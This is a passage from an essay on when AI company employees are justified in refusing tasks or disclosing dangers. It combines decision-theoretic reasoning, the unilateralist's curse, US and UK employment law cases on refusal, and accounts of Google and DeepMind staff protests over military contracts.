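But a large enough *B* can justify acting on almost any fear. At a million units, even public disclosure breaks even at a probability of 0.01 per cent. The usual mistake is to count unlikely catastrophes in *B* but not in *C*. Disclosure can also have terrible results if it gives attackers a working method or convinces a rival company that it has to hurry. Once *C* includes those results, the break-even probability may not be tiny.

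The employee's own losses, *K*, need separate treatment because the employee bears them whether or not the alarm is true. Including them raises the break-even probability to (*C* + *K*) / (*C* + *B*). If the engineer loses the equivalent of 20 units in pay and prospects by refusing, the figure rises from 9 per cent to 27 per cent. Between those two figures, refusing would be expected to leave everyone else better off, but by less than the engineer would lose. This is a good argument for laws against retaliation, which reduce *K* without reducing the company's losses from false alarms.

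### Many people with the same information

The formula describes one person with one estimate. Dozens of people at an AI company may have seen the same test results, and any one of them can go public without the others' agreement.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses this kind of situation, in which several people could each take an action that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if they estimate that the action would do good. The estimates contain random errors, so a harmful action can happen even when the group's average estimate is quite accurate, because it takes only one person who overestimates the action's value by enough.

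Suppose a release is harmless, but each of 20 staff members has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is so dangerous that they must tell the public. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. With five people it would be 23 per cent, and with 100 it would be over 99 per cent. In general, if each of *N* people has an independent chance *e* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

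The 64 per cent figure assumes that staff make mistakes independently, but at a real company they wouldn't, because colleagues read the same logs and talk to each other. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the chance of at least one mistake would stay at 5 per cent. The true figure is somewhere in between, and it is lower where staff can discuss their worries freely than where they keep them to themselves.

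One of the paper's examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, confided in colleagues and so set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but he couldn't take back what he had told his colleagues.

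The curse is therefore worst for public disclosure, which one person can make and nobody can undo. It matters much less for a confidential report, because an official still has to look at the evidence before anything happens. For refusal, it depends on whether one person can stop the work. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises in reverse when any one person can *block* something. If a release needs the signature of every member of a five-person safety panel, the most pessimistic member decides. But if Dana's manager can hand her task to someone else, her refusal blocks nothing and the curse barely applies.

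The same reasoning applies to the companies. If five of them could each release a dangerous kind of model, the one that most underestimates the danger will probably release it first. Staff who object are sometimes the only check on that mistake.

### What to do about the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone, and suggest three ways to follow it.

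People can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, which is close to Bok's advice and is the most natural remedy for Dana. This doesn't always work, because people may still disagree after seeing everything. When the dispute is over whether to release information, sharing it widely may be what they disagree about.

Staff can also correct their own estimates. Someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has acted. If 19 colleagues have seen the same logs and kept quiet, that is some evidence that the logs are less alarming than they look. In the simplest version of the paper's model, if only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead whenever the action looks at all beneficial. If any of four people could act, each should wait until the action looks better than neutral by one standard deviation of the error in their estimates.

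The remaining approach is to let the group decide while continuing to disagree: in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". People might defer to an existing law or institution, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Dana could ask herself whether most of the engineers who understand the test would want its flaws made public.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, is an obvious counterexample. Most people with the clearance to read them would presumably have voted against the leak, so if the decision had gone by majority vote, he should have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection and reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that the vote could perhaps include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. More importantly, they concede that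 if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may only bring the amount of dissent closer to the right level, and more conformity would make things worse.

### Silence has a bias too

Such pressures seem to be strong at AI companies, which pay staff well to stay. Under its old exit agreements, OpenAI also paid them to keep quiet after leaving. Saunders thinks staff are biased by their past work as well as by money. He argues that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong.

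A vote among current staff would also be likely to understate concern, because those who are most worried tend to leave. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of those who had spoken up against releasing critical-risk models were no longer at OpenAI by the time he wrote. Bostrom and colleagues point out a related problem with restricting votes to people who are able to act, since some of those who disapproved will have given up that ability.

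Some invented numbers show how the two biases interact. Suppose each of the same 20 people has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous release. If everyone acted on their beliefs, somebody would almost certainly raise the alarm about it. Now suppose that pay and fear stop 19 out of every 20 people who believe they should go public. The chance of a false alarm over a harmless release falls from 64 per cent to about 5 per cent, but the chance that anyone speaks up about a dangerous one falls to about 40 per cent.

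Whether the curse or the silence matters more is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ between companies. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, sides with the dissenters and says that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Managers have a motive to do this. For staff, the curse is a strong reason to consult others before an irreversible disclosure, but a poor reason to say nothing to a manager or a regulator.

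### A standard that rises with the cost of the response

The more damage a response would do if the employee were wrong, the stronger the employee's evidence should probably be. The break-even figures follow this pattern, and so does the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who go straight to the public only in limited cases, such as an imminent or manifest danger.

An employee needs only a specific reason to raise a concern inside the company. Before refusing work, the employee should honestly judge, as a professional, that serious harm is a real possibility, and be able to explain that judgement to a competent colleague. The standard for a confidential report to a regulator should probably be close to the standard for refusal. Before telling the public, the employee should think the harm is more likely than not, have evidence that would persuade an impartial outsider, and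 have asked someone qualified to look for mistakes.

Less drastic responses also produce evidence about whether more drastic ones are justified. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model would seriously help a novice make a pathogen. That is more than enough for an internal complaint, so she asks for a proper test. Suppose the test would flag a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If it flags the model, her estimate should rise to about 69 per cent, which is enough to justify even a disclosure that has only an even chance of working. If the model passes, her estimate should fall to about 3 per cent, and she can go back to work. If the company won't run the test, her estimate stays at roughly 20 per cent, which is enough to refuse to sign the report and to go to a regulator, but well below what she needs to go public.

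What she discloses matters as much as whom she tells. Telling the public that the company tested a version of the model that refused most questions would embarrass the company but wouldn't help an attacker. Publishing the model's answers about pathogens might help an attacker, so it has a much higher *C* and needs more evidence, even though both disclosures are public.

Urgency can justify skipping a slow channel, such as Dana's quarterly board. But it can't make weak evidence good enough for publication, because a deadline doesn't make the danger more probable, and a false alarm harms the public just as much on the ninth day as on the first.

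A fair objection is that nobody can tell a 9 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one, and that a frightened engineer will always find the number that permits what they already want to do. Bright lines avoid that problem. But the ordering of the responses still holds even if the percentages are unusable, and Osiel argues reasonably that people can work with looser standards. He would replace the manifest rule with a duty to disobey *all* unlawful orders, and excuse soldiers who make reasonable mistakes. He expects that more soldiers would then refuse criminal orders. The equivalent for AI staff would be to let them act on probable harm and forgive reasonable errors. The law does not always do this. In *Pierce v. Ortho*, New Jersey's highest court declined to protect a doctor who had objected to testing a drug whose safety was in dispute.

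Whether harm was obvious still matters when deciding whom to blame. The judges in the Kafr Qasim case had to decide whether they could punish men for obeying an order, so they were right to require that its illegality be obvious to anyone. An engineer deserves blame for knowingly writing a false score into a safety report, but not much for staying at work after missing a subtle flaw in a test, or after noticing one and being unable to decide what it means.

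## When does the law protect an employee who refuses a task?

Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer, at 44 times the concentration that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed in soft drinks. The team agreed at first that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Then everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the high-saccharin formula, apparently because the marketing division wanted it.

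Pierce refused to continue working on the drug. Her supervisor took her off the project and asked her to choose another at the same salary. She saw this as a demotion, resigned and sued. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed in her favour that she had lost her job because of her refusal, but still ruled against her by six votes to one.

Pierce's own testimony hurt her case. When a lawyer asked whether she had thought the saccharin was unsafe, she answered, "No. I didn't know." She called it a question of "potential harm" and accepted that her supervisor was entitled to a different opinion. Her lawyer conceded that her side would not call experts to show that the formula was dangerous.

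Studies in rats linked saccharin to bladder cancer, and in 1977 Congress required warning labels but temporarily stopped the FDA from restricting the sweetener. In 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens. So Pierce was probably wrong about the danger, at least at ordinary doses. But nobody knew that in 1975, and three months was a short wait for a safer formula. If a refusal needs only an honest professional judgement that serious harm is a real possibility, hers was easy to defend morally.

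### Why Pierce lost

The court used the case to create an exception to at-will employment. New Jersey employers may not dismiss someone for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Judges can find such a mandate in statutes, regulations and court decisions, and sometimes in a profession's code of ethics.

Pierce relied on the Hippocratic oath, but the majority thought its promise to do no harm was too general to forbid laboratory research. The FDA would have had to approve any trial on people, so the majority thought she could not have hurt anyone by continuing the work.

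Justice Pollock also wrote for the majority that "chaos would result" if a single doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued. Employees could still refuse work they thought unethical, but their employers could fire them for it.

Justice Pashman, dissenting, found more specific rules in two versions of the Declaration of Helsinki, the American Medical Association's guidelines and the Nuremberg Code, all of which limit experiments on people. He also pointed out that Pierce only wanted to stop working on the drug herself and had never claimed the power to stop its development. Ortho reassigned staff and continued the work.

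Pashman seems right about this. A right to step aside becomes a veto only when the company can't replace the employee who uses it. That can happen at an AI company, where perhaps three people understand a particular system, but it justifies limiting the right in those cases rather than denying it to everybody.

He also objected to the majority's reliance on the FDA, which might never have learned that a safer formula was possible. He asked whether Pierce was supposed to wait until the first infant was in front of her.

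In the earlier cases that the New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed, employees tended to win if they had refused to do something illegal and to lose if they thought something was dangerous. A New Jersey X-ray technician who refused to perform catheterisations could sue, because it was illegal for technicians to perform them. A United States Steel salesman lost his job after telling management that a new product was defective and dangerous. By his account, the company then withdrew the product, but Pennsylvania's highest court still rejected his claim, partly because he was not qualified to make technical judgements.

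### What New Jersey changed

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act, passed in 1986, forbids retaliation against an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that the employee "reasonably believes" is illegal, fraudulent or "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on matters such as public health and safety (text from FindLaw). The Act keeps the clear-mandate standard from Pierce's case, but employees no longer have to be right that the company is violating the mandate.

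Myron Mehlman, Mobil's chief toxicologist, benefited from the change. In September 1989 he gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary. One of them interrupted and said that the company's regular gasoline contained 5.7 or 5.8 per cent benzene, which causes leukaemia. Mehlman said this was too high. The manager replied that changing the refinery would cost several hundred million dollars. "You reduce it or do not sell it", Mehlman answered. Mobil barred him from his laboratory within two weeks and fired him in November, claiming that he had used company resources to help his wife's publishing business. The manager later denied the exchange. A jury didn't believe Mobil and awarded Mehlman about $6.9 million, roughly half of it in punitive damages.

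No Japanese law at the time expressly banned gasoline with that much benzene. The best evidence of a public policy was a voluntary guideline from an association of oil companies, which limited benzene to 5 per cent. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the award by four votes to two. The majority reasoned that the guideline worked like a regulation in practice, because the companies treated it as binding and it reflected a broad scientific consensus.

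Mehlman didn't need to know about the guideline when he objected. The majority wrote that the act's purpose "is not to make lawyers out of conscientious employees". Under the court's test, employees must reasonably believe that the activity is illegal, fraudulent or harmful to the public, and the activity must be substantially likely to conflict with a recognised source of public policy.

Justice O'Hern, dissenting, thought a private association's guideline might establish company policy but could not establish public policy. He saw Mehlman, like Pierce, as a scientist who disagreed with something that no clear rule forbade.

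The two cases probably came out differently as much because of the evidence as because of the act, and Pierce might well have lost under the act too. Mobil argued that it hadn't sold gasoline with more than 5 per cent benzene, not that such gasoline was safe. The New Jersey Supreme Court said the act protects people who object to conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful or "indisputably dangerous", and it repeated an earlier ruling that a "controversial, unsettled" policy is not a clear mandate.

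At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies made a voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below set thresholds. An engineer in New Jersey could cite that promise as Mehlman cited the benzene guideline. But the oil companies had agreed on a number, while each AI company sets its own thresholds, and scientists agree much less on where those should be.

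In a later case, *Lippman v. Ethicon* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that the act protects "watchdog" employees, whose job is to find problems, while they do their ordinary work. Joel Lippman, the chief medical officer of Ethicon, a maker of surgical devices, repeatedly told colleagues that products were unsafe. Ethicon fired him shortly after it recalled one of them, citing an alleged office relationship. A trial judge had dismissed his claim because raising safety concerns was part of his job. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning, which would have given people who test AI models for dangers less protection than their colleagues. It also held that watchdog employees don't have to exhaust internal channels first.

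### Illegality in California, danger in New York

Many of the leading AI companies are in California, where section 1102.5(c) of the Labor Code protects an employee from retaliation for "refusing to participate in an activity that would result in a violation" of a statute, rule or regulation. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court held that the activity must actually be illegal for this protection to apply, so a reasonable but mistaken belief is not enough.

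California gives more protection to employees who *report* suspected violations, because they need only reasonable cause to believe someone is breaking the law. An engineer who misreads a regulation can therefore safely report the company but can't safely refuse the work. This is odd, because a mistaken refusal often does less damage than a mistaken report. The best argument for it is probably that a report leaves the decision to somebody else, whereas an employee who refuses immediately acts on their own reading of the law.

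New York's Labor Law 740 is much broader. Since January 2022 it has protected anyone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the person reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A dangerous practice doesn't have to break any law. Before 2022 employees had to prove an actual violation, as in California. The New York law also covers many independent contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models.

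### Danger to the worker

Most federal protection for refusals began with physical danger at work. At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers had to walk on a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor to pick up parts that fell from a conveyor. In June 1974 one of them fell through and died. Less than two weeks later, two others refused to go onto the screen. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put reprimands in their files.

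An Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule protects a worker who refuses in good faith to face a condition that a reasonable person would see as "a real danger of death or serious injury". The worker must have no reasonable alternative and too little time to get the danger removed through the normal legal channels, and where possible must first have asked the employer to fix it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), but noted that workers who rely on it risk discipline if a court later decides they acted unreasonably.

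OSHA's rule allows for a reasonable mistake about the danger, but the danger must be to the worker, and programmers are seldom in danger from the programs they work on.

### Danger to the public in particular industries

Congress has given employees broader protection in some industries where their work can kill members of the public. Truck drivers may refuse to operate a vehicle if they have "a reasonable apprehension of serious injury to the employee or the public" because of the vehicle's condition. The driver must have asked the employer to correct the problem, and the danger must be one that a reasonable person would consider real.

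Railway workers may refuse to work in hazardous conditions, and may refuse to authorise the use of hazardous equipment or track that they inspect or repair. The danger must be imminent, the worker must have no reasonable alternative, and where possible the worker must tell the railway first. The authorisation clause would be a useful model for AI because it covers an inspector who is in no danger but won't approve something that could hurt others. A model evaluator who won't sign a safety report is in much the same position.

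The nuclear industry's statute protects employees who refuse a task only if federal nuclear law forbids it and they have told their employer that it is illegal. Nuclear plants operate under detailed safety rules, so a dangerous instruction will often also be illegal. AI developers have far fewer such rules, so a clause copied from the nuclear statute would protect far fewer of their staff.

### Why refusing one task counts as a partial strike

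American labour law gives private-sector employees, with or without a union, a right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that this right protected seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, even though they gave no formal warning.

The machinists stopped all their work. Employees who instead stay on the job, collect their pay and refuse only the tasks they object to are usually conducting a partial strike, which the law doesn't protect. In *NLRB v. Montgomery Ward* (1946), clerks at a retailer refused to handle orders transferred from a branch where workers were on strike. A federal appeals court accepted that the clerks could have gone on strike themselves, but held that they could not stay at work and "select what part of their allotted tasks they cared to perform".

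Strikers give up their wages, and the courts see this as the price of putting pressure on an employer. Partial strikers disrupt the work while still being paid, so in effect they set their own terms of employment. This reasoning suits pay disputes better than conscientious refusal, because an employer may punish ten engineers who decline one dangerous task and do everything else more freely than ten who walk out, even though the first group causes less disruption.

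A full walkout might not protect the engineers either. The right to act together covers employees' interests as employees. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, declined to protect nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were concerned about the residents and not about their own working conditions. The law also excludes supervisors, and an engineer who refuses alone normally doesn't count as acting together with others.

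A union contract can help protect an employee who refuses a task alone. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver acting on his own refused to drive a truck that he thought had bad brakes. His union's contract let drivers refuse unsafe vehicles, and the Supreme Court held that a person who honestly and reasonably invokes such a clause is acting on behalf of everyone it covers. Staff at Google DeepMind have demanded a right to refuse dangerous projects, which would be most useful if the company agreed to it in a binding contract.

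### What religion or belief adds

Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel in an Indiana foundry. When the foundry closed, his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. Every other department also made weapons. Thomas quit because his religion forbade him to produce arms, and the state denied him unemployment pay.

In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that Indiana violated the religious freedom of Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, by denying him unemployment pay after he quit rather than make tank turrets. The court ruled for him even though a fellow Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work and Thomas himself had been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons. Religious beliefs, it wrote, "need not be acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others". The ruling entitled Thomas to unemployment pay, but not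 to keep his job while refusing to make turrets.

Civil rights law can protect the job of an employee who refuses a task on religious grounds. Employers with at least 15 staff must accommodate religious objections unless doing so would cause undue hardship, and since *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) the hardship has to be substantial in the context of the business. An employer would struggle to show that if a willing colleague could take over the task in an afternoon. The federal agency that enforces the law also counts moral beliefs as religious if they are held "with the strength of traditional religious views".

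Oddly, a pacifist engineer who refuses to work on a targeting system can be protected without any evidence that the system is dangerous, while a colleague who refuses because careful tests show that it will hit civilians may have no protection. The colleague's objection is a prediction about a machine, and it becomes a matter of conscience only if the colleague adds a conviction such as "I must not help to kill people". The employer may then dispute whether the conviction or the prediction is the real reason for the refusal.

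British law explicitly distinguishes beliefs from opinions. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination over philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), a tribunal held that a manager's belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could be protected. But it must be a real belief, and not "an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available". An engineer's estimate of what a model will do is an opinion of that kind.

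### Serious and imminent danger in the United Kingdom

British employers can't dismiss staff at will, and after a qualifying period most employees can challenge a dismissal as unfair. The Employment Rights Act 1996 adds a protection that starts on the first day of the job. An employer may not dismiss an employee for taking "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons from" a danger that the employee reasonably believes is "serious and imminent".

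"Other persons" include the public. In *Masiak v. City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat. The employment tribunal rejected his claim because the danger was to customers, not staff, but the appeal tribunal overturned that decision. The British rule is therefore wider than OSHA's, and unlike the American trucking statute, it covers every industry. Whether an employee's steps were appropriate depends on all the circumstances, including what the employee knew and what advice was available.

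The main difficulty for AI staff is showing that harm is imminent. A dangerous model might cause no deaths for months, whereas customers would have eaten the chicken within the hour.

### Dana and the bomb filter

Suppose Dana, the engineer with the badly run test, now works on a filter that stops her company's model from giving detailed help with building bombs. Mining customers complain that the filter blocks ordinary questions, and her manager tells her to remove it. No law requires the filter. Dana has tested the model without it and thinks somebody will probably use the model's instructions to kill people. Her colleagues think bomb-makers can already find the same material online. She refuses this one task and offers to do everything else.

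LawAI uses a similar danger, a model that gives extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives, to show gaps in the law on reporting.

| Rule | Does it protect Dana? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Pierce* (New Jersey) | No | A statute, regulation or professional code that clearly forbids removing the filter |
| New Jersey's 1986 act | Probably not | An industry standard requiring such filters, which companies treat as binding |
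| California Labor Code 1102.5(c) | No | A law that makes the removal illegal |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Quite possibly | A court finding that the danger is too speculative |
| OSHA's rule | No | An urgent physical danger to Dana at work |
| Trucking, rail and nuclear statutes | No | A similar statute for AI developers |
| Federal labour law | No | A union contract with a right to refuse |
| US religious accommodation | No, if she relies only on her tests | A sincere religious or comparable moral objection |
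| UK danger rule | Probably not | Evidence that someone is about to use the instructions |
| UK protection of belief | Probably not | A deeper ethical conviction behind the refusal |

New York law gives her the best chance of protection. Several deaths would be a substantial danger. It is harder to say whether the danger is specific, because she can identify the filter, the instructions and the test results, but not a victim, a place or a date. Her colleagues' disagreement shouldn't defeat her claim, since the law requires her belief to be reasonable, not universally shared. An employer would still cite that disagreement to argue that the danger is speculative.

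Two AI whistleblower measures would do little for her directly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53, California's AI law, protects employees who disclose certain dangers and violations. The law has no separate protection for refusing to create them. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress that six senators introduced in May 2025, would cover people who provide information about AI dangers or violations or who help with investigations, but not people who only decline an assignment.

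SB 53 may indirectly help some employees who refuse a task. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If a company promised in its framework to filter out help with biological weapons, quietly removing that filter could violate SB 53, and section 1102.5(c) would then protect an engineer who refused to remove it. This probably doesn't help Dana, because SB 53's list of catastrophic risks doesn't cover conventional explosives. The engineer might also lose the protection if the company first changed its framework and published a justification, as the law allows.

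Dana would do well to keep her warning separate from her refusal. She could first explain the danger to her manager in writing and report any suspected violation through a protected channel, then decline the task. In some states the company could still legally fire her for declining, but not for the report. It may be hard to prove which was the reason. In a case that the New Jersey Supreme Court cites in *Mehlman*, the only doctor available for about 300 patients at a veterans' home objected to the staffing and refused to treat some of them. He lost because the evidence showed that his employer had dismissed him for the refusal, not the complaint.

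Dana should also do no more than refuse. Another New Jersey employee, who supervised a hospital's blood bank, destroyed blood samples, allegedly to protest how the hospital identified them. The courts treated the destruction as the reason for the dismissal and rejected the claim. If Dana secretly broke the new version of the model to keep the filter in place, she would probably lose for the same reason, even in New York.

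## What have AI staff refused to do, and did it work?

AI staff have seldom tested these laws, because few have openly refused an assigned task. Most of those who objected signed letters and kept working, and a few resigned. The best-documented disputes concern military work. Many were at Google, where staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026.

### Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google eventually abandoned the contract, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Google also published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. Those principles led it to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract, according to Turner's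 *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a smaller group of engineers, in Google's cloud division, had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on machines cut off from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, but postponed it after the engineers objected.

These victories didn't last, though they did delay the work that staff opposed. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israeli public bodies (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, nearly seven years after adopting them. That December it brought its Gemini models to a Pentagon platform for 3 million personnel, and the Alphabet Workers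 Union said it was "deeply troubled" (*AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War*, 2025). Turner guesses that the Pentagon now runs Gemini for classified work on servers with no connection back to Google, the kind of separation the engineers had refused to build.

Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The reviewers' job was easier in one respect because the product's purpose was obvious.

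### The letters of 2026

Later that month the Pentagon gave Anthropic a few days to drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused. Google and OpenAI staff responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their own leaders to keep the same limits. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It claimed the deal protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

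More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified AI contracts. Google signed one anyway in late April. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust the safety settings and filters when the government asks. It includes a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Turner regards the statement as non-binding.

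A contract like this makes it very hard for staff to prove harm, because the uses are classified. An engineer may never learn whether Gemini helped to select a target. Staff will probably never get evidence of a particular misuse, so they have to base any objection on the wording of the contract and what the customer has said it wants.

Protest worked at Google in 2018 but failed in 2026. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been "very direct", and that it came from making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. In 2018 Google could end the protests by giving up one contract. In 2026 it also had to consider how the government might punish a refusal, having just seen what happened to Anthropic, and several of its competitors were signing similar deals. A letter from 600 staff who would probably keep working anyway was unlikely to outweigh those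 pressures.

### Turner's search for one irreplaceable person

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had already concluded that petitions wouldn't be enough. His campaign began in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people and he learned that Google supplied cloud services to agencies within the department. It soon grew into an attempt to stop the Pentagon deal. Turner judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers quit, but might listen if a few people it could hardly replace were ready to leave.

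Turner settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean had in effect already promised to quit if Google accepted a deal without limits. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal, and several senior colleagues signalled that they would back Dean.

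Turner didn't want the plan to depend on those colleagues, because Pichai could break up a group by persuading only some of its members. If he offered the most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, a few might accept. The others would no longer know who was still willing to leave, so they would stay too.

Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic after Turner approached him. The New York Times later reported that the Google signatures had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on the company.

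Meanwhile Turner used holiday time to write a 25-page counter-proposal. Under it, Google would require appropriate human control whenever its AI helped to select and attack a target, and would forbid customers to use its AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-person body under the chief scientist would review contracts. Managers could overrule this body, but AI staff would learn about it from a yearly report. Over lunch in March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. In April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received their assessment. After Google signed, he left without another job.

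Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks a threat would have won at least one binding term. That inference may be wrong, since Google could have turned Dean down too. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would still have supplied it. So the most Turner could realistically have achieved was to get Google to walk away, which might have encouraged other companies to do the same.

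Dean left in August to found a start-up, and said Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep him. That suggests Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean. But no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon, and he left months after the signing.

### Who should decide what is lawful?

Hassabis defends military work by arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can take for granted that democratic values will win. He says Google's principles haven't changed, because the company still requires a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that this isn't a principle, because a company that decides case by case has made no promise it could break. Turner seems right that removing a list of forbidden uses is a change, whatever one thinks of the new policy.

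The case for "all lawful use" is stronger than the case that nothing changed. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, whereas Google's engineers are unelected. An army also can't make plans that depend on software if each supplier adds its own rules about how to fight. Within a company, managers are the ones who answer to customers and shareholders for the contracts it signs.

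This is a good reason not to give staff a veto over national defence. It's a weaker reason for a company to accept every lawful use, because a private supplier is normally free to decline a sale, as Google did with the drone contest. Accepting every lawful use also relies on the law having kept up with AI. Turner points out that lawmakers didn't write surveillance law with AI in mind, so an agency might lawfully use AI to analyse personal data on a scale no legislature considered.

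The argument is weakest against an engineer who only wants to be excused from the work, since the company can still build the product and the government can still buy it.

### The DeepMind union

DeepMind's UK staff have asked for each employee to have a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. In May 2026, the Communication Workers Union balloted its members at DeepMind, and 98 per cent of those who voted backed a bid for recognition, which would let the union negotiate for about 1,000 London staff. Employees outside the union had no vote. The workers also wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 commitment and set up an independent ethics body.

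On 19 May management rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). This started a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. After that, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). On 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that a ballot was coming soon for a group of staff that now numbers 1,200.

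The unions' chances have improved since April 2026, when the law stopped requiring 40 per cent support, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Under the old rule, 480 of the 1,200 would have had to vote yes. Now the unions need only a simple majority of the votes cast, so if 300 people vote, 151 yes votes are enough.

Winning union recognition may not give staff the right to refuse work. DeepMind's lawyers argue that staff can negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which technologies they work on. In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite the Union asks for bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays", which gives the lawyers' argument some support. If they are correct, staff will have to persuade the company to grant the right voluntarily.

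A right to refuse particular projects would also not help some of the people who want it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, worked on routing electricity more efficiently and objected to what the rest of the company was doing. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She resigned in October and criticised Google publicly despite a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Google then told its UK staff that it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving, Breese reports. Liguori won that concession, but Google kept its military contracts.

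Engineers who improve Gemini for ordinary customers may also be improving it for the Pentagon. The union's campaign therefore includes "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. US courts might treat that as an unprotected partial strike.

### A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign

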